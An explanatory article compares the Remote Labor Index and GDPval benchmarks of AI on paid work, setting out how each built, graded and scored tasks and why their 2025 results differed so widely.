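# The Remote Labor Index and GDPval: why two tests of AI on real work gave such different results

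## What are the two tests, and what did they first report?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) and GDPval are standard tests of how well artificial intelligence does paid work. In both, graders compared an AI's finished files with a human professional's. The AI company OpenAI released GDPval on 25 September 2025, and RLI followed about a month later. In the first results, experts rated the best model's work on GDPval as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, while the best system on RLI succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

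RLI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems freelance projects that professionals had already completed and counted how often the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety took the 2.5% result to mean that AI could not yet automate most economically valuable work. A month earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from GDPval. He wrote in *Import AI 429* (Clark, 2025) that models were extremely close to fitting into some 44 niches of the economy as well as humans do.

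In both tests, the brief is the written description of the work a client wants done, and the deliverable is the set of finished files handed over at the end. The reference deliverable is the one produced by the human professional. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with files, instructions and limits on time and money. RLI's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the human's and acceptable to a reasonable client. GDPval's key figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which expert graders rate the AI's deliverable better than or equal to the human's.

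### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which was also the starting point for choosing its jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they selected the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, except in retail trade, which yielded only four, for a total of 44. They identified digital occupations using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4o labeled every listed task as digital or not. The researchers then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its work was digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

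The list of occupations in OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), is broader than the phrase "knowledge work" suggests. It includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, concierges, recreation workers and supervisors of police detectives. GDPval tests only the desk work in these jobs. A nurse's task, for example, might be to write a care plan.

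People from each occupation wrote the tasks. OpenAI required at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and about one applicant in ten was successful. Writers based their tasks on their own past work and supplied a brief, a reference deliverable and usually some reference files. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, with an average of five, and sent it back for revision if it was unclear or unrepresentative.

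Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) printed one task brief in full on a conference poster for *GDPval*. In it, the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets prospective members stay on the property, and the concierge team needs a written procedure for booking them in. The model receives one document with the steps and another with screenshots, and has to turn them into a branded PDF that works in print and on screen. Other tasks are more technical. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) describes one in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and delivers a 3D model with a slide presentation.

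The full set holds 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the briefs and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the scores it reported come from this open set. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at 7 hours of expert work. In the open set, the median task takes 5 hours, a quarter take less than two and a half, and the longest takes 100.

### How the experts graded

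A grader from the relevant occupation looked at the brief, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers ran every model three times on every task, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score is based on nine comparisons per task, or nearly 2,000 across the 220 tasks. The score for a single occupation is much less reliable because it depends on five tasks.

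The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't edit the content, and the models had recognisable styles. OpenAI's used em dashes heavily, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with a view about AI could therefore have guessed where the work came from.

Experts grading work in the same field also often disagreed about which deliverable was better. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two people tossed coins to pick a winner. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the graders considered style, structure and layout as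 well as correctness.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an AI model to grade the work. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But the grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models grade their own answers more favourably. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI released it as an experimental service and kept human experts for its own headline scores.

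### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, came first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. GPT-5 followed at 38.8% and OpenAI's older o3 model at 34.1%, both with their reasoning effort set to high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 and well above GPT-4o, a spring 2024 model that came last at 12.4%. RLI also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

The leading figure, 47.6%, has caused some confusion. The first version of the paper described it as "just over half" of tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues corrected this to just under half in the revised *GDPval*. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* presented it as how often the AI did better than an expert, but the figure also includes ties. Graders preferred the human's work outright in 52.4% of comparisons with Claude.

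Scores varied a lot with the kind of work. The strongest models were close to parity with the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, and win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Scores varied even more by file type. According to figures The Decoder took from one of the paper's charts, Claude won 48% of the time on slide decks, 46% on PDFs and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The Decoder suspected that neat formatting was swaying the graders. That may be part of it, but Patwardhan and colleagues pointed out that different occupations produce plain text and slide decks, so we can't tell from the chart how much of the difference comes from the layout and how much from the task.

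The researchers sorted the graders' written reasons and found that models seldom lost because of factual errors, which appeared in only 2% to 3.5% of each model's samples. Failures to follow the brief were more common, particularly for Gemini and Grok. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples and Grok in 6%, compared with under 2% for Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5 had more trouble with broken formatting.

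A second group of experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's version and most often rated them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's version better than the human's.

The setup made some difference to the scores. OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their companies' own apps, which handled files better than the programming interfaces did, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 percentage points. OpenAI also wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The company improved the software around the model too, in part by having the model choose the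 best of four attempts. GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors 64% of the time, down from 86%.

### What the scores were worth in time and money

OpenAI's announcement claimed that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. OpenAI added that these figures counted only the time and price of running the model. Someone still has to check the work, and in an appendix Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much of the advantage remains when an expert does so.

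In the simplest case an expert asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough, for which the researchers used its win rate. On the open set H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model. In a second version the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

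| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

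Values below 1 mean that using the model takes more of the expert's time or money than working without it. GPT-4o, the fastest and cheapest of the four models, fell below 1 because reviewing its failures took more time than its successes saved. With these review times, a model has to succeed on roughly 28% of tasks before using it saves anything, and o4-mini is only just above that.

The estimate could understate the savings, because it doesn't account for users adjusting the brief and getting quicker at reviewing after a failed attempt, and it leaves out the reviewing that many offices already do of human work. It could also overstate them, because it omits the harm from catastrophic mistakes that reviewers miss. In some of these occupations, that harm could outweigh all the hours saved.

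### The limits OpenAI named

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged that GDPval leaves out much of working life. Its tasks are self-contained, and none requires talking to another person, using proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on much unwritten knowledge of a workplace. The model gets its instructions and delivers once, without asking questions first or revising after feedback. The tasks are also precisely specified. In OpenAI's own example, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before anyone knows that a legal brief is the right thing to write, but a GDPval task starts after that conversation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reached a similar view from the scores by occupation, finding that models did well when they were given all the context and less well in jobs that depend on inferring what a client wants.

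The experts rated 89% of the briefs as well-specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect in real work. But somebody else has often already worked for hours to make a brief that clear.

The researchers tested how much this mattered by shortening the briefs to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it failed to work out the missing context. The researchers tested only GPT-5, on an earlier version of the open set whose win rates do not match the published ones, so the experiment is better evidence that missing context lowers performance than of how much it does.

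## How does the Remote Labor Index score an agent, and why did agents fail in 2025?

For RLI, Mazeika and colleagues bought finished jobs from freelancers, whereas GDPval's experts wrote tasks modelled on their past work. On Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for single projects, 358 freelancers supplied 550 jobs at prices from $15 to $200. A complete project consists of the client's brief and files, the freelancer's finished work, and the freelancer's own figures for the job's price and hours.

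The researchers removed most of the 550 projects. They kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to do the job, and if a reasonable client would have accepted the freelancer's work. They replaced real company names and logos with invented ones, blurred clients' faces and asked for better copies of low-resolution files. They also added some projects in rarer categories from other sources. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes the resulting tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained.

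The final set holds 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video and animation is the largest category, at 13%, followed by 3D modelling at 12% and graphic design at 11%. The set leaves out some kinds of work, including tutoring and most writing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. *The RLI public set* contains ten of the projects. The researchers keep the other 230 private so that AI companies can't train models on them.

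### From brief to verdict

In one project, a client wants five short animations to market a new design of wireless earbuds. The clips have to show the silicone tips, the charging case and a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery. The client supplies five pictures: three views of the earbuds, one of the case and one showing how the battery comes out. The freelancer has to deliver five video files and the 3D models of the earbuds and case.

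An agent receives the same brief and pictures, with an instruction to make only the listed deliverables and ask no questions. The rest of the setup varied by agent in 2025. The researchers ran two finished products, Butterfly Effect's Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as they were. They ran Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands, a scaffold that works through a command line, and added tools for generating images, speech and video. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a virtual desktop to operate with a mouse and keyboard, for one hour by default. They tried GPT-5 both ways and reported the better result, which came from the command line. The average attempt cost $2.34 and no agent reached the $30 limit, so money was not the constraint.

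Three trained evaluators then compare the agent's files with the freelancer's, using a browser-based viewer that opens video, 3D models, architectural drawings and working web pages. Each evaluator picks one of three verdicts and writes a justification:

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference deliverable, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
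2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the reference deliverable.

The agent passes if a majority of the evaluators choose 2 or 3. If the freelancer's version has a small defect or lacks a minor component, the evaluators accept the same problem in the agent's version. They stop and fail the agent's work as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable. They had up to 20 minutes for each comparison but took 11.4 on average, partly because many of the errors were obvious. GPT-5's attempt at the earbud project failed.

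### Four ways to count success

The automation rate counts a project that nearly passed the same as one for which the agent submitted nothing. To measure progress short of a pass, evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables for the same project and decided which came closer to satisfying the brief. They judged by overall quality only if both agents had completed the project. The researchers used these comparisons, and the ones against human work, to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. They set the human baseline at 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated side.

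The third measure, dollars earned, adds up what the freelancers charged for the projects that an agent completed. The fourth, autoflation, is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of buying all the projects. For each one, the buyer takes the cheapest acceptable work on offer, whether from an AI or the freelancer:

autoflation = Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ) / ΣPᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the freelancer's price for project i, and Cᵢ is the lowest cost of getting acceptable work from a human or an AI. If no AI can do the job for less, Cᵢ equals Pᵢ and the project adds nothing to the saving.

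Suppose three projects are priced at $200, $600 and $2,000, and an AI completes only the first, at a cost of $10. The automation rate is one in three, or 33%. Dollars earned are $200 of $2,800, or 7.1%. The buyer saves $190 of the $2,800, so autoflation is 6.8%. The test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a related measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. Here the savings are 95%, 0% and 0%, which average about 32% because the $200 job counts as much as the $2,000 one.

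### The 2025 results

| Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Dollars earned, of $143,991 | Elo score (decimals dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 411 |

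The researchers published only pass rates, but readers can calculate the number of passes from them. Scale Labs says it scores agents on only the 230 private projects, yet the rates on its leaderboard are consistent with 240 projects. For example, five passes out of 240 is 2.08%, and no whole number of passes out of 230 gives that rate.

The agents passed so few projects that luck affects their scores a good deal. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, a standard binomial calculation gives Manus a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%. Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only four projects, which is too small a gap to rank the agents by.

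Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. The six projects it passed were worth $287 on average, more than the median project but less than half the mean. The $22,500 project alone accounts for nearly 16% of the total value of all projects, so an agent's earnings depend heavily on whether it can do a few very large jobs. Mazeika and colleagues report that autoflation had reached about 4% by October 2025. It can be higher than any one agent's share of the money because a project counts if any agent completes it cheaply.

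Manus's Elo score implies odds of about 17 to 1 that an evaluator would prefer the human's work. The six Elo scores are weak evidence of steady improvement from older models to newer ones, though the researchers read them that way. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, yet it scored higher than GPT-5, from August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September.

### What was wrong with the work

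The researchers sorted the evaluators' written justifications, from roughly 400 evaluations, into four types of problem.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
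| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance from one 3D view to the next |

The shares add up to 114% because one deliverable can have several problems. Scale AI wrote that this happened often, and gave a jewellery project as an example. The client supplied an image of a ring and asked for the diamond to be changed to a different cut. The agent ignored the image and generated pictures of two new rings, which looked amateurish and didn't match each other. But the 114% total suggests that multiple problems were fairly uncommon. If every deliverable had at least one of the four problems, at most about one in seven had two or more.

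The length of some briefs helps explain why work ended up incomplete or inconsistent. One client wanted an apartment redesigned, and supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a materials board and a 3D source file. The client also wanted six furniture layouts, a clean redrawing of the original plan, and separate plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. All of these have to describe the same rooms, so an agent hasn't done the job if its bathroom pictures are attractive but don't fit the floor plan.

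The few successes were mostly in audio and image work, with some in report writing, data retrieval and simple web programming. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. Manus's two Halloween adverts for Facebook passed, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5's interactive map of happiness scores around the world.

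Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating things from a simple prompt and bad at complex editing or at following a precise brief with many steps. The ring fits that conclusion, but several of the successes fit it less well. Separating vocals from a recording is editing. The Halloween adverts had to include the client's own recipe pictures and three set pieces of text, and the map had to take all its scores from the client's spreadsheet.

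Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures happened because agents could not check their own work, particularly when they had to look at it closely or try it out. An agent can check a report by reading it back or code by running it, but to check an earbud animation it has to watch the clip, notice that the battery doesn't slide out properly, and fix the 3D model. Buildings, games and websites are hard to check for the same reason, and agents did badly on them.

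This explanation covers more of the cases, though the researchers inferred it from evaluators' comments and did not test it directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only five projects even though its instructions told it to take screenshots of its files and inspect them. GPT-5 passed two projects with the virtual desktop, which gave it a screen to look at, and four with the command line. The difference is small, but if GPT-5 had lacked only a view of its work, it should have passed more projects with the desktop.

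The length of a project seems to affect an agent's chance of success less than one might expect. The 2025 agents passed too few projects to test this, but newer models passed enough in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that their success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

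### How reliable the grading was

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work passed, but almost everything failed, so agreement this high could arise by chance. If two graders each failed 97.5% of projects at random, without opening the files, both would fail the same project 95.06% of the time (0.975²) and both would pass it 0.06% of the time (0.025²). They would agree on about 95.1% of projects, slightly more than the real evaluators did. This comparison, which the researchers did not make, doesn't show that the evaluators were guessing, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

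The comparisons between two AI deliverables are more informative because no single answer dominated in the same way. Evaluators could say that the first was better, the second was better, or neither was. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. So they could tell better work from worse, at least among deliverables that mostly fell short.

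The best evidence that the automation rate is accurate comes from two rounds of checks. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, so it is unlikely that much bad work was wrongly passed. Two of the researchers also re-examined AI deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

However, 50 is a small sample. If evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of the work, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, so the researchers could only say with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than 5.8%. They did not calculate how high the true automation rate could be as a result. If 5.8% of Manus's failed projects should have passed, its true rate would be 2.5% + 0.058 × 97.5%, or about 8.2%.

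This bound is close to a worst case, because a sample with no errors suggests an error rate well below the maximum. The 50 deliverables came from several agents, so the bound applies to Manus only if evaluators judged its work the same way as the other agents'. The check can't distinguish a true success rate of 2.5% from one of 5%, but it can rule out that evaluators' mistakes turned a score like Claude's 47.6% on GDPval into one near zero. It could not have revealed whether the standard itself was too strict, because the two researchers judged the work by the same rules as the evaluators.

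## Why did similar models score near expert level on one test and near zero on the other?

Both teams tested GPT-5, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval and passed 1.7% of the projects on RLI. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the work tested, because they see GDPval as covering kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They take its scores as a sign that AI could help a lot of workers, but not as a measure of whether it can complete a whole project from brief to finished files.

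That is only partly fair to GDPval. Its tasks also start with a brief and end with finished files, and many belong to a single profession, such as the engineering task of designing a test bench for a cable-winding system. But a GDPval task is usually one piece of an employee's job, whereas an RLI project is everything the client paid for. The tests also differ in other ways that could have affected the scores.

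| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them, drawing on past work | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
| Main kinds of work | Research and writing, mostly in Office files and PDFs | Video, 3D, design and audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Graders | Experts from the occupation | Trained evaluators |
| Average time per comparison | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
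| Do graders know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| Main question | Which deliverable is better? | Is the AI's work as good, and would a client accept it? |

The GDPval medians are for the 220 open tasks. OpenAI valued each task at the hours it takes times the median US wage in the occupation, while RLI mostly uses the freelancers' own prices.

### The kind of work

RLI leans towards multimedia largely because evaluators must be able to judge a deliverable by looking at it or listening to it, according to Brand and Burnham. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded 18 of Upwork's 64 categories, most of them for practical reasons. For example, customer service needs contact with clients, and the evaluators' viewer can't run desktop applications.

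The Remote Labor Index left out content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many content-writing projects, so the researchers expected to learn little from them. The final set has no projects from any of Upwork's four writing categories. The researchers did not remove individual projects from other categories for being too easy for AI.

A hypothetical example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose writing had made up a fifth of the test, and an agent had passed half of the writing projects and 2.5% of the rest. Its automation rate would be

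0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 12%

That is nearly five times the published score, but still far below Claude's 47.6% on GDPval. The share of writing and the 50% success rate are invented.

GDPval's results by occupation are better evidence because they compare different kinds of work on the same test. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* gives Claude Opus 4.1's highest and lowest win-or-tie rates. The model scored 81% on tasks for counter and rental clerks and 76% for shipping and inventory clerks, but 17% for film and video editors and 2% for audio and video technicians. So on the GDPval tasks most like RLI's, one of the best models of 2025 did almost as badly as the agents did on RLI.

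With only five tasks per occupation, 2% is about one win or tie in 45 comparisons, and another five tasks might have given a noticeably different result. Leaving out the two audiovisual occupations would also have raised Claude's overall score only slightly, from 47.6% to about 49%.

Plain text was among the models' weakest formats on GDPval, and several of the few projects they passed on RLI were audio or image work, so the gap isn't simply a matter of AI being good at text and bad at media. Media work also varies widely. Separating a singer's voice from a backing track is a much narrower job than modelling a pair of earbuds and animating them in five matching videos.

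Mazeika and colleagues argue that RLI's mix of projects is far closer to real freelance work than that of earlier benchmarks. Their case is reasonable on project length, since the average time for 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers matched RLI's average.

Their argument about the kind of work is weaker. They had an AI model sort the RLI and GDPval briefs into software, research and writing, or other work. For Upwork, they sorted only the category names, so a category with 100 jobs counted as much as one with 10,000. They acknowledge that a count of jobs would lean more towards software. Since they also say AI does relatively well at software, a test weighted by jobs might well have produced a higher score than 2.5%.

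### The length of the work

Brand and Burnham say RLI's scores are low because the projects take people longer and because AI models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text. They judge from the public projects that people spend those hours on fiddly details. The earbud animations took 60 hours, an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for specified instruments took 30, and the apartment design took 22.

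There is good reason to suspect that task length contributed to the gap. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, and the research group METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses METR's trend to judge how soon AI could rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, and considers the trend a reasonable guide there because the job is a well-defined software task.

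In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 analysis of RLI, three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, passed longer projects about as often as shorter ones, or slightly more often. If length were the main obstacle, they should have passed longer projects much less often.

This is fairly strong evidence against length as the main explanation, but it has limits. Even the best of the three models passed fewer than 40 projects, so there are few passes in each group. The freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of projects have no figure. The three models had up to 24 hours per project, while the agents that worked through a virtual desktop in 2025 had one hour by default, so length may have hurt those earlier agents more.

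The hours in the two tests are not directly comparable either. RLI's projects add up to more than 6,000 hours and about $144,000, or a little over $20 an hour. OpenAI estimates that an average GDPval task takes 404 minutes and costs $361, or about $54 an hour. The median RLI project took more than twice as long as the median GDPval task but was worth only $25 more. Part of the difference in length may therefore reflect who did the work and what they charged, rather than how hard the work was.

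A short task can be hard for a model. Brand and Burnham's review covers a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. Its tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers take an expert about two hours. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on them, while the best score on GDPval, whose tasks average seven hours, was 74%. The comparison is rough, because Mercor refined its tasks to make them harder for AI and mixed the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

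### The standard of judgment

GDPval's grading was at least nominally blind, while RLI's evaluators knew which work was the freelancer's. They had also been warned in training about common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images, or pixel images when the client had asked for vector graphics. Evaluators who know what to look for will find more faults, and those who distrust AI may be harsher than a client would be. Both effects would lower RLI scores. But knowing which work was the freelancer's could also help the AI, since evaluators had to forgive minor flaws that the freelancer's version shared.

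The question graders answer is probably more favourable to the AI on RLI than on GDPval. On GDPval, a usable report that is slightly worse than the expert's counts as a loss. An RLI evaluator can pass work that is slightly less polished than the freelancer's, as long as it satisfies the brief equally well and a reasonable client would accept it. The one exception is that a model can win a GDPval comparison with poor work if the expert's is even worse, whereas RLI also requires the AI's work to be acceptable.

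Patwardhan and colleagues published enough about GPT-5's losses to estimate how much this matters. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and reviewers rated about 29% of those losses bad or catastrophic, so about 18% of all its deliverables (0.29 × 61%) were unfit for use. If all the others were usable, including the wins and ties, GPT-5 would score about 82% on a simple test of acceptability, compared with the 39% of comparisons it won or tied.

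The 82% figure is generous, because some of the work that reviewers called acceptable but weaker lacked useful detail, and an RLI evaluator might have failed it for not satisfying the brief as well as the human's version. But even a much stricter count would leave GPT-5 far above 1.7%. The difference between the questions graders answered can't explain RLI's low scores, and it probably makes the gap look smaller than it would under a common standard.

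RLI's method of combining evaluators' verdicts puts the AI at a slight disadvantage compared with GDPval's. If one of three evaluators accepts a deliverable, GDPval averages the verdicts and gives the model a third of a win, while RLI follows the majority and gives it nothing. But RLI's evaluators rarely disagreed, so this can't have made much difference.

GDPval's graders also spent at least five times as long on each comparison as RLI's did, which gave them more chance to find hidden errors in both the AI's work and the expert's. RLI's quicker evaluations could have let bad work through, but the researchers rechecked all the work that passed. Brand and Burnham raise a doubt about both tests because the published methods give little detail on how graders were made to judge work as a paying customer would, instead of by its appearance.

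### Where the tasks came from

Brand and Burnham consider RLI's tasks more realistic than GDPval's because clients had commissioned most of the work. Experts writing tasks for a test might make them tidier than clients would, which would raise GDPval scores. But both teams checked that the supplied material was enough to do the job, and neither let the AI ask the client questions.

The freelancers' choice of projects may also have mattered. They received an average of $41 for each piece of old work. RLI would be harder than ordinary freelance work if they tended to offer pieces they were proud of, but it might be easier if they sold whatever was easiest to find and hand over. The researchers did not measure this.

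Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes much of the gap to GDPval giving models unusually detailed instructions, while RLI's freelance briefs are underspecified. The general idea has some support, since GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the briefs.

RLI's briefs are not especially vague. The researchers stayed close to the clients' wording where they could, but they asked freelancers for missing information. The apartment brief even gives a minimum width in pixels for the bathroom pictures. Most of the failures described in the RLI paper, such as empty files and truncated videos, did not come from misunderstanding a vague request.

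GDPval's main scores count every attempt, so Claude's 47.6% does not reflect only its best work. Windfall Trust also writes that GDPval's near-parity with experts depends on multiple attempts and human review, but OpenAI used these in a separate experiment with GPT-5 and in its estimates of time and cost.

The kind of work is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Claude's scores on GDPval's audio and video tasks come close to RLI levels, even though graders judged those tasks the same way as the others. The evidence on task length is mixed, and neither the standard of judgment nor the origin of the tasks seems able to explain a gap this large.

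### What people concluded from the gap

OpenAI presented GDPval as evidence that AI can take over routine tasks and leave people more time for creative work and judgment. Gizmodo reports that the company stressed that most jobs involve more than tasks someone can write down. In the revised paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that others could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and say employers should not use them to justify hiring or firing.

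This is less reassuring for freelancers than for employees, because a client on Upwork often writes the task down and pays only for that task. GDPval also didn't measure what happens to the time that AI saves. An employer could use that time to give people more interesting work, or could employ fewer people.

Jason Hausenloy, one of the RLI researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy." The 2025 results support that well for animators and 3D designers, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who mostly writes reports, because the researchers had removed the writing categories in advance.

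Some press coverage drew broader conclusions than RLI supports. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) said that office automation might be further off than the hype suggested. RLI includes some office work, such as data entry and presentation design, but it mostly tests creative and technical production. GDPval has far more office work, and the leading models performed close to expert level on it.

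*Beyond the Hype*, a blog post from the United Nations University, recommends citing RLI to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. It calls 2.5% the success rate on "the easy stuff", arguing that the researchers left out harder work such as customer service and project management. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded those categories because that work requires dealing with clients or working in a team, which a standardised test can't easily include. They also left out writing because AI could already do much of it, which the post doesn't mention.

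The near-zero score on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence against any claim made in 2025 that agents could already take over freelance work in general, but it is less useful for judging a five-year forecast, which depends on how quickly the score rises.

In a February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham treat the two results as compatible. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best RLI score, at 4%, and GPT-5.2 Pro had the best GDPval score, at 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. The gap had grown from 45 percentage points to 70, and GDPval was closer to saturation, where top scores are too high to separate good models from better ones.

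Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on both tests would not show that AI can automate whole jobs, because the tasks come without a company's policies, half-finished files or changing priorities. They expect progress on the tasks to change office work roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

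Mazeika and colleagues are less confident that people will keep that role. They point out that when machines replaced human calculators, the workers could retrain for jobs the machines couldn't do. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills and could learn the new jobs. If so, it might take over the planning and checking too.

They accept, however, that an agent could pass every RLI project and still do worse than people at work the test leaves out. Their argument therefore depends on whether skill at self-contained projects carries over to work with clients and colleagues, and neither RLI nor GDPval includes such work.

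## How far have scores risen since, and how much is due to better test setups?

The best score on RLI rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, mostly in the second half of that period. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only 4.17%, passing four more projects than Manus had. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares its RLI score with three others.

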